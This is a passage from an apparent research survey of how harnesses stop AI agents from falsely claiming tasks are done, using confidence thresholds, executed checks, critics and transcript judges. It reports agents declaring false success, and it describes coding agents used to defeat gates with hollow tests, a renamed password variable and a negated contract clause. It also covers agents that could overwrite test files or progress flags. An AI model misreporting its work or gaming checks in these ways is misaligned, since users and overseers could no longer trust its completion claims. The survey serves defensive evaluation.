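| StreamStop | Reasoning before each action | The same action with less reasoning | No |
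| BELT | Reasoning before an answer or action | Correct answers at lower cost | No |
| AgentStop | The whole task | Less energy spent on failures | No |

CaRT is the most relevant of these to stopping too early, because in half of its training examples the model should continue. But someone else asks the questions and makes the diagnosis, so the model never evaluates its own work.

Some systems protect against stopping too soon. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 15 agents revise their answers in rounds and lets a model decide when to finish, but only after at least two rounds. Stopping this way kept accuracy nearly the same at 49% of the cost, while stopping on confidence scores did worse. *SeekerGym* (2026) asks agents what fraction of the relevant passages they have found and uses conformal methods to put a margin of error around their estimates. A user who learned that a search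 was between 40% and 70% complete would know not to end it yet.

The restart experiment with web-research agents is still the closest test of using a confidence threshold to block an agent from finishing. Agents whose final confidence was below 90% had to start over. To test the idea on longer tasks, researchers would need to reject the agent's first attempts to finish, let it continue, and record whether the extra work helped. Those runs could provide the missing calibration data.

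### When tasks or models change

The main objection to thresholds is that they stop working when the tasks or the model change. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a predictor on tasks it had not seen, ending runs once its confidence in success or failure reached at least 90%. Its predictions for those runs were right 90% of the time on one benchmark but only 84% on another. In the video experiments, the researchers set each confidence threshold on one benchmark and reused it on two others. For one agent running GLM-4.6V, the threshold reduced accuracy by 2.1 points on the original benchmark and 5.7 points on one of the new ones.

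To test the effect of changing the model, Cao trained a predictor on some coding agents and applied it to others. Calibration errors usually differed little between two agents it hadn't been trained on (a median of 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure). There were two persistent exceptions, which an average across agents would have hidden. The predictor's confident predictions of success for GPT-5 mini overestimated the success rate by about 14 points, even after correcting for that model's overall success rate. Its predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were too confident by about 11 points.

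One response is to recalibrate for each kind of case. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) groups similar cases and applies Platt scaling to each group separately, which generally improved calibration. This helps with kinds of cases the developer has already seen, but a new kind of task has no past cases to calibrate on.

Another approach is to find signals that carry over to new tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed, and reports better calibration and discrimination on new tasks without retraining. BELT's transfer from math to text games is also encouraging. But a signal can still rank runs well on new tasks when the runs it scores at 90% no longer succeed 90% of the time, so the developer would still have to check the threshold.

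The threshold also changes the runs. Oh and Lee warn that once StreamStop alters an agent's actions, the agent may reach situations that its training data doesn't cover. An agent would have the same problem if a threshold forced it to keep working.

Recalibrating after every important change is safest, but it can take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agent's completion claims are false, a developer needs at least 59 claims above the threshold, all of them true. If the agent passes the threshold on one task in ten, it would have to attempt about 590 tasks, and someone would have to check every claim that passed.

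## Requiring an executed check before the agent may finish

A completion gate can avoid the calibration problem by running a check instead of relying on the agent's confidence. In the `auth.ts` example, the harness would intercept the closing message, run the tests itself and end the run only once they passed, whether the agent was 60% or 99% sure of its fix.

Requiring an executed check protects against overconfidence in particular. The overconfident agent in the earlier example skipped a check that was well worth running, and this requirement would have forced it to run one. The developer wouldn't need to know how overconfident the agent was, but somebody would have to write the check.

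### A proof that "done" means done

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) puts such a gate after every step of a run. Before work starts, a language model turns the request into a series of steps, each with a check that a computer can run. The harness then starts a fresh agent session for each piece of work. The session reads a file with the plan and progress so far, does its work, runs the check for the current step and saves the result. If the check passes, the run moves to the next step. If the check still fails after a set number of attempts, the run stops and records that it did not succeed.

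Deng proves that such a run can't end in false success if three assumptions hold. Let G mean that the user's goal has been met, and let g_s be the condition that step s is meant to bring about.

- **Sound checks:** if the check for step s passes, then g_s is true.
- **An enforced gate:** the harness marks a run as done only if the check for every step on its path has actually run and passed.
- **A complete plan:** if g_s is true for every step on the path, then G is true.

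Suppose the harness has marked a run as done. The gate is enforced, so every check on the path passed. The checks are sound, so every g_s is true. The plan is complete, so G is true.

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. A check that wrongly rejects good work can stall the run, but it can't produce a false claim. In a pilot with four small coding tasks, Goal-Autopilot wrote correct code for all four. On two, it reached the 15-minute limit before the final check had run, so it did not claim to have finished.

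A developer can confirm that the gate is enforced by reading the harness's code. Whether the other two assumptions hold depends on how good the checks and the plan are, and the theorem doesn't establish how often they hold. The proof also assumes that each condition stays true once its check has passed, but later edits can break earlier work. If each edit had a 5% chance of breaking a finished step, the step would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten edits. The plan therefore needs a final step that reruns the earlier checks.

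### Plans that drop a requirement

In Deng's early tests, the assumption that the plan is complete sometimes failed. Across 84 runs on small coding tasks, Deng found three real false successes, all from Goal-Autopilot running on the cheapest model. In each case, the agent passed every check in its plan, but the plan had left out part of the request.

One request was for a file called `hello.py` with a passing test, but the plan checked for `hellopy.py` and required no test. Another was for a calculator that could evaluate arithmetic expressions and reject malicious input. The plan specified a function that adds two whole numbers, and the agent wrote one. The third was for a program that removes duplicate web addresses even when they differ in capitalization or a trailing slash, but the agent's code removed only exact duplicates.

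Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the request before any work begins. A short script checks that every Python file named in the request appears in the plan, and that the plan mentions tests or rejected inputs if the request does. If the script finds nothing wrong, a language model looks for other missing requirements. With the script alone, the cheapest model's false successes on seven tasks fell from three to none, but its true successes also fell from two to none. The audit blocked six of the tasks and the seventh ran out of time.

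The script searches only for matching words, so a plan that named the right file and included a test would pass even if the test checked the wrong behavior.

### How many tasks the gated agent finished

An agent that never declares a task finished makes no false claims of success, so the number of tasks it completes matters as much as the number of false claims. Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with two other designs in 3,150 runs. Reflexion has the agent reflect on its mistakes and try again, while StateFlow moves it through defined stages without requiring an executed check at the end. Each design attempted 20 small tasks with hidden traps and 50 real bugs from open-source projects (SWE-bench Lite), five times with each of three models, under a ten-minute limit.

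| Outcome of 1,050 runs each | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and reported as done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False success | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Correct but not reported as done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without success or a claim of it | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of success claims that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

Deng's table lists 85 correct completions for Goal-Autopilot, but with that figure the row adds up to 1,055 runs. The 26.67% success rate reported for the small tasks corresponds to 80. Deng also counts three runs as honest stalls, although they were recorded as "done" and failed the hidden test. Counting them as false successes would raise the false-success rate to 1.2%.

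Which design is better depends on how harmful a false success is. Suppose a correct, reported completion earns 1 point and a false success loses λ points. Goal-Autopilot scores 80 − 10λ and StateFlow scores 293 − 263λ, so Goal-Autopilot scores higher when λ is above 0.84. When λ is above 8, both score below zero, which is worse than not running an agent.

Goal-Autopilot fixed none of the real bugs in 750 attempts. It claimed success in five of them, and all five claims were false.

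The audit blocked 866 of the 1,050 runs before the agent did any work, including at least 683 of the 750 attempts at real bugs. One possible reason is that bug reports often mention many files, and the script rejects any plan that leaves one out. Of the 184 runs that got past the audit, 10 (5%) ended in false success.

Deng describes StateFlow as the same kind of design without the gate, and credits the gate with the whole 24-point difference in false success. But StateFlow's runs also didn't have to pass the audit. A fairer test would compare the two designs only on runs whose plans passed the audit. The experiment shows that refusing to start most tasks prevents false claims, but not how much the executed checks add.

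A fault in the first round of the experiment made both comparison designs appear to claim success falsely in every run. The agent software had rejected a command option, so no model had run, and the harness had counted a clean exit as a claim of success. Deng noticed the fault only because a 100% rate looked suspicious, then fixed it and repeated all 2,100 runs.

### Checking an answer against its evidence

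Coding tasks often come with tests, but an agent that looks up figures in a database has no test suite to run. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination, a gate for such tasks. The agent must submit a certificate with its answer, and a program that uses no language model checks whether the answer follows from what the agent's tools returned.

Suppose a user asks how much one shop's sales rose from March to April. The harness keeps a receipt for every tool call, recording the agent's request, whether the call succeeded, the value returned, and the shop and dates that value covers. The certificate identifies the task and includes digital fingerprints of the task description and all the receipts, which tie it to this run. For each required part of the answer, the certificate gives the claimed value, the receipts that support it, and the operation that calculates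 the value from them.

The program works through the certificate in order:

1. It confirms that the fingerprints match the task and the receipts.
2. It confirms that every required part of the answer is present.
3. It confirms that each receipt exists, comes from a successful call and covers the right shop and dates.
4. It confirms that the task allows the stated operation, which must come from a fixed list that includes sums, differences and rankings.
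5. It repeats the operation and compares the result with the agent's answer.

If the receipts show sales of 410 in March and 460 in April, the program subtracts 410 from 460 and accepts only 50. An agent that cited another shop's April sales would fail at the third step. When any step fails, the program returns a reason and the agent must continue.

Liu first planted eight kinds of fault in 36 tasks. The program accepted none of the 288 faulty results, while an existing completion critic accepted 252. This is weak evidence because Liu designed the faults around what the program checks.

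The more useful experiment let agents act on the verdict. Agents started each task either with all the evidence they needed or with something missing or wrong that they could still fix. The main analysis used 22 new tasks, each repeated three times with each kind of start, for 66 starts of each kind.

| | Evidence-Carrying Termination | Existing critic and its controller |
|---|---|---|
| Premature endings from 66 incomplete starts | 0 | 40 |
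| Supported completions from all 132 starts | 97 | 92 |
| Finished work wrongly refused, from 66 complete starts | 0 | 0 |

A language model that reviewed the whole run did worse than the program, with 18 premature endings and only 64 supported completions.

The gate prevented far more premature endings than it added completed tasks. If both systems completed all 66 tasks that started with full evidence, as the last row suggests, then Evidence-Carrying Termination completed 31 of those that started with incomplete evidence and the controller completed 26. In the other 35, the agent with the gate never produced an acceptable answer. Each run allowed at most four decisions and three extra tool calls, so a larger budget might have helped.

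Per run, the gate used 0.90 more turns and 4,653 more tokens than the controller, and cost $0.00246 more. Over 132 runs, the extra cost comes to about 32 cents, or less than one cent for each premature ending the gate prevented. At that price the gate would be worthwhile for almost any task, but the figure leaves out the work of specifying the requirements.

Liu's setup gave the program those requirements in advance, specifying which parts an answer needed, which dates it should cover and which operations it could use. In Deng's terms, the experiment assumed a complete plan. The tasks were also synthetic, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, did all the planning. In the 18 runs that tested three new kinds of fault, the gate allowed no premature endings, compared with 6 of 18 for the controller. This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show how the gate would handle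 faults that nobody anticipated.

A valid certificate shows that the answer follows from the receipts. If the database is wrong, or the software that writes the receipts is faulty, a false answer can still pass.

### How a perfect score can mislead

Researchers can test a gate by giving it work they know is bad. *Bounded Loops* did this for gates from a catalogue of 69 tasks in areas such as law, finance, medicine and software. It took files that a gate had correctly accepted, damaged them in known ways and ran the gate again.

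The gates had already passed review and shipped, but the tests found 47 defects, 34 of which let bad work through. One gate checked that a set of accounts balanced. Empty accounts also balance, so an agent could have passed it by deleting the records. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of known cases, so it never examined an invented citation to a law report that wasn't on the list.

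Some of the faults came from five coding agents, each of which saw a task's purpose but not its gate. They had to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. One wrote a test that imported and asserted nothing. Another kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation underneath. Renaming `password` to `passwd` was enough to pass a gate that looked for passwords in code.

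After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 mechanically damaged files. This was to be expected, because the developers had used the same kinds of damage to find and fix the defects. They then froze the gates and tested them on a new kind of fault.

The original damage had emptied each file or replaced its contents with blank space or filler text. The new damage kept each file's structure but removed the content, leaving headings with no text, functions that did nothing and blank required fields. The frozen gates accepted 14 of 60 such files, or 23% (95% interval: 14–35%).

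Ten of the 14 gates applied a rule to every item in a list, such as requiring each dataset to have an approved license, and an empty list always satisfies such a rule. Three gates accepted legal documents with nothing under their headings. The developers had already found and fixed that defect in a gate for operating manuals but had not checked whether other gates had it.

In Wald's terms, the new result greatly reduces how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose work is equally likely to be right or wrong before the check, and the gate never rejects right work. If the gate accepts 2.2% of wrong work, the upper limit consistent with 0 of 171, then work that passes is 98% likely to be right. If it accepts 23%, that likelihood falls to 81%. An agent's real faults would differ in mixture from both sets, so neither rate predicts how a gate will perform in use.

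Retries can make bad work more likely to pass the check. If a check accepts 5% of bad work and an agent submits five bad attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 23%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since the agent reads why the last one failed. It may use that information to fix the work or to pass the check without fixing it.

### Who controls the check

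Even a good check provides little protection if the agent can edit it or report its result. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* gives an example from a weaker arrangement. When Claude worked on a large project over many sessions, a later session would sometimes see how much was already built and declare the whole project finished.

Anthropic's remedy was a feature list, a file of detailed requirements that the agent writes from the request in its first session. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 requirements. Each entry describes a feature, lists steps for testing it and is initially marked `"passes": false`. One entry requires the "New Chat" button to create a fresh conversation, and its steps include clicking the button and looking for the conversation in the sidebar. In later sessions, the agent can see from the flags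 how much work remains.

This gives the agent a better view of the whole task, but it isn't a gate unless the harness controls the flags. According to a write-up of a 2026 conference talk by Anthropic staff (AI Engineer, 2026), the team chose the JSON format because models were less likely to overwrite it, but the format doesn't prevent them from doing so. In its prompting advice, Anthropic similarly recommends writing tests before the work starts and telling Claude that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests", but an agent can ignore that instruction.

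*Bounded Loops* enforces the separation in software. After each of the agent's turns, the harness scans the workspace and stops the run if the agent has changed a protected file. It also looks for new configuration files that would change which tests run, because an agent could use one to pass without editing the tests.

One of its experiments shows why the agent's own report isn't enough. A coding agent wrote its files to a private folder instead of the project folder and reported "Created and verified". The gate inspected the project folder, found nothing changed and rejected the work four times before the run stopped. The agent may not have been dishonest, since it had created a file, but the user would not have received it.

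A harness can also leave the decision to a separate verifier that can inspect the work but not change it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes such a system. The working agent submits a claim that the task is finished, with its evidence, any unresolved questions and the name of whoever is responsible. The verifier accepts or blocks the claim, and it blocks anything ambiguous. It cannot repair the work, because the record would then no longer show whether the original was good enough.

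In Nguyen and Tran's data, 1,791 of 1,800 verification attempts with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in acceptance. This is not a task success rate, and it is weak evidence about real use. Almost 98% of the records came from a single source, and only 17 came from production work. The verifier blocked 8 of those 17, so the high overall rate comes almost entirely from synthetic runs. They did not compare these results with runs without the gate or independently check whether the blocked claims were wrong.

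The case study also included a second checker that only gave advice. It marked 518 cases as risky, but the system had blocked only two of them. If that checker had controlled the gate, it would have stopped a lot of work that the verifier accepted. The case study offers a useful design for keeping an audit trail, but no evidence that the gate reduced false success.

### Whether the gate only moves the problem

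The main objection to executed checks is that they still depend on judgement, because someone has to decide what "done" means and write a program that tests for it. If they leave something out, the check will pass bad work, and users may trust that result more than the agent's word. Deng's `hellopy.py` run and the legal documents with empty sections are both examples of this.

But people can read a check before the agent starts work and test it with planted faults. Deng could see that the plan for `hello.py` had dropped the test just by comparing two pieces of text. *Bounded Loops* describes a repair to its accounting gate that benefits every later run using the gate. An agent's private judgement that it has done enough is much harder to inspect or repair.

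This reply is most convincing when many runs share the same check. A company that processes thousands of refunds can justify the work of testing the program that confirms each refund in its database. The reply is less convincing when a model writes new checks for each request, as in Goal-Autopilot, because people may never review them. The model may also misread the request the same way when it writes the checks and when it does the work, and requiring the agent to pass those checks before finishing would not reveal the mistake.

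Testing a gate has some of the same weaknesses as calibrating a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a gate accepts fewer than 5% of faults, it must again pass 59 trials without an error, although planting faults takes less work than checking completion claims by hand. The result still applies only to faults like the ones planted, and the rate can change a lot for other kinds, as it did with the hollow files.

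Planted faults can be mislabeled. In *Bounded Loops*, the gates seemed to miss the new kind of damage 21 times, but seven of those results were labeling mistakes. For example, one task required that no test contain a fixed delay. Emptying the tests removed the delays, so the gate correctly accepted them.

Developers also need to test whether a gate rejects good work, since that error can keep an agent working until its budget runs out. *Bounded Loops* reports six gate defects that its developers found by hand, of which four let bad work through and two rejected good work. The gates' documentation mentioned three of the four that let bad work through but neither of the two that rejected good work. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is plausible because someone writing a check may never think of the valid inputs it will reject.

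A gate is also less useful as agents improve, because their work is less likely to contain errors for it to catch. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which the agent building an app and a separate evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each stage of coding. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator found important faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, it was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, but still helped with the hardest parts. Developers should therefore reconsider which gates to keep whenever they change models.

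### Work with no adequate check

Some work has no test that a program can run. Anthropic's example is visual design, where no pass-or-fail test can show whether a layout feels polished. A program can confirm that the buttons work and the text is legible, but a dull design could pass both checks.

Developers sometimes replace such a judgement with something measurable. One gate in *Bounded Loops* treats prose as readable if its sentences average no more than 25 words. Short sentences can still be confusing, so an agent could pass this gate by splitting its sentences without making the text clearer.

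Sometimes nobody knows all the requirements in advance. The patient-case benchmark could check the result because its designers had created the cases, but a hospital would often have to investigate a real case before it could write the check. A gate could still confirm any steps known in advance, such as placing an order.

Claims that nothing remains to be found are hard to check for a similar reason. A program can confirm that an agent searched a list of databases, but not that no relevant paper exists elsewhere. Some results also arrive long after the run ends, so an agent can prove that it submitted an insurance appeal but not that the appeal will succeed.

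Developers may give up on checks too soon, though. *Bounded Loops* has a category for requirements that no program can test. Its developers initially put four faults there, but all four turned out to leave traces a program could detect. In one case, an agent had replaced a software change's description with an unrelated one. A program can detect that none of the original words remain, even though it can't determine what the original author meant.

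For many tasks, a program can check part of the work, and a person or another model has to judge the rest. *Bounded Loops* proves that requiring both to approve can't let through more bad work than the program would alone, however poor the second judge is. The only harm a poor judge can do is block good work. If either approval were enough, a poor judge could let through bad work that the program had rejected, so the harness in *Bounded Loops* doesn't allow that rule.

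## Asking the agent to recheck, or a second model to review

If no program can test the whole task, a developer can ask the agent to check its own work or have a second model review it. Both options rely on a model's judgement, and the evidence on how reliable that judgement is is mixed. In a large experiment on coding tasks, critic models raised the share of tasks solved by 4 to 10 percentage points at little extra cost. But when models read transcripts of customer-service conversations, they could barely tell false claims of success from real successes.

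### Seventeen ways to ask for a check

The coding experiment comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* in October 2026. They tested 17 designs with seven models on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each task. The designs ask for a check at four different points:

- Before the work starts, the harness adds an instruction to run the finished work instead of just rereading it.
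- During the work, the harness sends up to four reminders to run whatever the agent has edited.
- When the agent tries to finish, a completion gate sends it back once, either to recheck its work or with a message that the task is not complete.
- After the agent finishes, a separate critic tests the work and reports any faults for the agent to repair.

The agents solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks without any of these checks. The table shows the average change in percentage points and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the check.

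| Type of check | Designs | Change on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Change on SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate asking for a recheck | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13 for the best | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20 for the best |
| Gate rejecting completion | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
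| Separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Reminding agents to check their edits is an easy improvement because they rarely do so unprompted. Depending on the model, agents followed only 6% to 14% of their file-editing turns with a recognizable check before the next edit or the end of the run. When reminded after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time.

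But a reminder doesn't ensure that the agent checks the right thing. In one task, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. It cut the running time from four minutes to under a second, confirmed that the output was unchanged and declared success. It failed because the grader also required the query to be nearly as fast as a reference solution.

### Sending the agent back to its work

At the gates that reject completion, the harness sends the agent a message that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place. Every run that reaches the gate gets this message once, and the harness accepts the agent's next attempt to finish.

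The bluff does make agents do more work. After a rejection that looked like a message from the user, they typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. After a request to inspect their changes, they typically took only 4 to 6 more steps. The extra work sometimes led to a real repair, as when MiniMax-M2.5 found after a rejection that its search pattern for dates in log files missed any date that came before the network address on its line.

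But rejecting every claim of completion also sends back work that was already right, which wastes money and risks breaking it. Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages, each showing a specific text. It reported that everything worked, and the harness asked it to test the result as a user would. The agent pushed test content to both pages and left it there, so the grader failed the work. In a run without that request, the same model restored the required text after its tests and passed.

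Qwen3.7-Max had a similar accident on this task after it was told at the start to test its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It rebuilt the repository but still failed. These accidents are examples of δ in the quickest-detection model, the risk that further work breaks a finished task. A test can also break things if it changes the files or server it is testing.

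Gates of this kind can't help an agent that never tries to finish. Kimi reached the ordinary gates in only 50% to 65% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore made two of the gates act early if the agent was still working after 80% of its time. On SWE-bench, this raised the average effect of a recheck from −0.3 to +4.1 points.

### Critics that test the work

Each critic started without any context from the agent's run. It received the task and the agent's changes, and could run commands in the environment where the agent had worked. It was told to list the requirements, test each one and count a requirement as met only if a test confirmed it. It could not fix the work itself. If it objected, the agent got one chance to revise, and the harness accepted the revision without another review.

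In one case, Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten an old accounting program in Python, and the two versions gave the same results in its own tests. The critic tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero. The original program's records have no space for a minus sign, but the Python version wrote one, which made the record too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed. In the run without a critic, Qwen also declared success after its own tests, and failed.

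A correct objection can also come too late. A critic found that GLM-5.2's program did not finish cleaning up after a user canceled its work, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it finished fixing the problem.

Critics cost less than rejections partly because a run can end once the critic approves the work. The critic model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was also cheap, at $1.19 per million output tokens compared with $5.37 for the two largest Qwen models in the experiment.

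More reviewing helped, but the gains shrank quickly. With one type of critic, a single review gave 62.7% accuracy on Terminal-Bench at $0.47 per run. Allowing a second round raised accuracy to 65.6% at $0.61, and allowing four rounds raised it only to 66.1% at $0.77. Four critics reviewing the same work separately did almost as well for less money, at 65.8% and $0.62, because the agent revised its work once instead of after every round. For Kimi, however, the second round lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.3%.

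### How far the critic result can be trusted

With 31 Terminal-Bench tasks and three attempts at each, the standard error of one model's gain could be as high as 7 points. For the average gain over seven models, it is at most about 3 points. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the critics' gains of 5.9 to 9.5 points on these tasks, but it could explain the 3.5-point difference between the best critic and the best gate. The difference in cost is clearer.

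On SWE-bench, much of the average gain from using a critic came from Kimi, which improved by 14 to 21 points. The average gain was 3.9 to 6.6 points across all seven models, but 1.9 to 4.8 points without Kimi.

Zhang and colleagues also tested visual work, such as games and interactive charts, which an ordinary program can't fully grade. Human raters compared results made with and without a check, without knowing which was which. Results made with critics won more often than they lost, by an average of 13 to 24 percentage points. But one model, Qwen3.8-Max, had a margin of 71 to 92 points, and without it the average falls to between 4 and 13. Critics still look useful for visual work, but for most models the benefit looks much smaller than the overall average.

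The choice of tasks may have made the gains look larger. The researchers first ran four of the seven models on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, then chose a balanced mix of tasks the models usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. A set with more borderline tasks gives any check more chances to change the result. They also adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing how the models did without checks. If they reused those runs as the baseline, the models would tend to do better under any design on tasks they had failed by bad luck. That effect was probably small, since four of the 17 designs lowered average accuracy on SWE-bench.

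Only one model served as critic, and all seven agents ran on models from Chinese companies. The results may differ for models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or with a stronger critic. The experiment measured task accuracy and did not count false claims of completion. Even with the best type of critic, 35% of the Terminal-Bench runs failed.

### Judges that only read the transcript

Advani tested whether models could spot false success by reading 295 of the customer-service conversations described earlier, including about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task and stated their confidence. He tried five versions of the request, including one that gave them a checklist to work through and another that left out the agent's closing message.

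The best combination for telling false successes from real ones was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, with an AUROC of 0.640. Several others were no better than guessing. The 0.640 probably overstates Sonnet's ability, because it is the highest of many scores from a small sample.

Advani attributes the poor results to the agents' confident closing language. Judges rated conversations ending in phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" as much more likely to be complete than those in which the agent admitted failure. Much of that difference is reasonable, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed.

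A smaller test isolated the effect of the wording. GPT-4o took runs where the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing messages to claim success, leaving the rest of each conversation unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). Confident wording can therefore mislead a judge, but it doesn't explain the whole problem, since removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640.

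Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.537 for judges that read lists of calls to the everyday apps. This result is weak evidence about how well the judges detect failure, because the test compared false successes with honest failures. Both are failed runs, so a perfect judge would have rated every run as failed and scored 0.5.

### A simple text classifier

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service conversations. It counts single words and pairs of neighboring words, gives more weight to the rarer ones and combines the weighted counts into a score. After training on conversations with known outcomes, it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. Two classifiers with more complex designs reached about 0.83.

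Part of this success may come from how Advani labeled the data. He identified false successes by phrases in the closing message, but real successes could end in any way, so a classifier could do somewhat better just by recognizing those phrases. Removing the 30 most useful words and word pairs barely changed the results of one classifier, which suggests it also used other information.

The classifier transferred poorly to new kinds of work. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its average AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 50 labeled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised this to 0.79, and adding 100 of each raised it to 0.83. A company would need to check a few hundred conversations by hand whenever it added a new service, or more if false successes were rare.

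Advani estimates that if a company reviewed the most suspicious 10% of conversations, one of the classifiers would find 72% of false successes and the best judge would find 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The reported error rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations could find only 22% of them. The classifier still clearly beats the judge on AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

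Half of the conversations the classifier flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. The classifier could help a company choose which conversations to investigate, but it can't show whether a particular refund went through.

### Reading about the work or testing it

The obvious difference between the two experiments is that the critics in the coding tasks could run the agent's work, while the customer-service judges could only read the transcript. By running the work, the critics could discover facts that weren't in the transcript, such as the missing space for a minus sign.

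Missing information can't fully explain the judges' failure, though. In one version of the test, Advani gave three judges the full task specification, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. They could compare that list with the agent's recorded actions, but Sonnet's AUROC was still only 0.632.

The agent's own account did not consistently mislead the critics. Two of the four critic designs included the agent's reasoning and messages. On Terminal-Bench, these two produced gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for the other two. On SWE-bench and the visual tasks, they did about the same as the others or worse. Critics may have been less likely to take the agent's claims on trust when they could test them.

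The experiments also measured different things, and a critic can be useful even if it is bad at telling good work from bad. Suppose an agent gets 55 of 100 tasks right, and a critic flags half of the 45 failures and a fifth of the successes, an AUROC of 0.65. If the agent repairs half of the flagged failures, it gains about 11 successes. If it breaks a tenth of the flagged successes, it loses about one. Accuracy rises from 55% to about 65%, but about a third of the final results are still wrong.

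The same critic would be a poor monitor for a company that only wanted to know which results to trust. The two findings may not conflict, because the coding experiment showed that objections led to repairs, while Advani tested whether a verdict alone was reliable.

The judges were also older models, from 2024 and 2025, and a software fault is often easier to demonstrate than a mistake in applying an airline's refund policy. Neither study tested the effect of access directly by having the same model review the same finished runs twice, once from the transcript alone and once with permission to test the work.

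### A reviewer that never sees the agent's account

Access to the work does not guarantee a good review. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Salesforce that operates desktop software, mostly by writing code. When the agent tries to finish, a separate reviewer receives only the original request and access to the computer. The reviewer can read files and run commands but can't edit anything, and it never sees the agent's plan, messages or reasons for finishing. If the reviewer rejects the work, the agent gets the reason and tries again, for up to three rounds.

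The reviewer must also look for the result in the place the user named. In one example, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the downloads folder contained all 14, but the reviewer checked the calendar's own data and found only eight.

The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 108 long tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. It reached the reviewer in 105 of them, and the table compares the reviewer's final verdicts with the benchmark's grades.

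| | Reviewer passed it | Reviewer rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 | 1 |
| Not fully correct | 68 | 8 |

Eight of the nine rejections were right, but the reviewer also passed 89% of the imperfect results. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a result is correct. Of the results it reviewed, 28% were fully correct, compared with 29% of those it passed. In Wald's terms, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.08, compared with 1.58 for the weak software test in the earlier example and 19 for the strict one.

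These figures include only the reviewer's final verdicts, so they understate how much it found. The reviewer sent the agent back in 28 tasks, and six of those ended in full success. The agent's success rate was 26.9% with the reviewer and 23.1% without it, a difference of only four tasks, which could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is good at catching structural faults, such as missing files or unsaved changes, but usually can't tell whether the values inside a file are right. They judge that a structural check could have caught only 14 of the 68 results the reviewer wrongly passed. Most of the others contained a wrong value or came from a misread instruction. The reviewer never sees the agent's reasoning, but it works from the same sources and may misread them in the same way.

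The reviewer did sometimes catch a wrong value. In one task, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads again from the original records and noticed that the agent had used an outdated status. But hiding the agent's account removes only one source of error. The reviewer still needs a way to check the answer without repeating the agent's mistake, such as a test case with a known result.

### The goal commands in Claude Code and Codex

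Both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have a `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until it meets a condition the user sets. A user might type `/goal all tests in test/auth pass`. The two products differ in which model decides whether the goal is met and what that model can see.

In Claude Code, a second model decides. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from the company's cheaper Haiku family. That model gives one of three verdicts:

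- **Not yet met:** Claude continues, using the evaluator's reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** the harness clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator can't open files or run commands, so as of November 2026, Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that Claude's output can demonstrate and to state how Claude should prove it. A test result works well because Claude runs the tests and the output appears in the conversation. If Claude ran the wrong tests and described them as the full set, the evaluator might be unable to detect the error.

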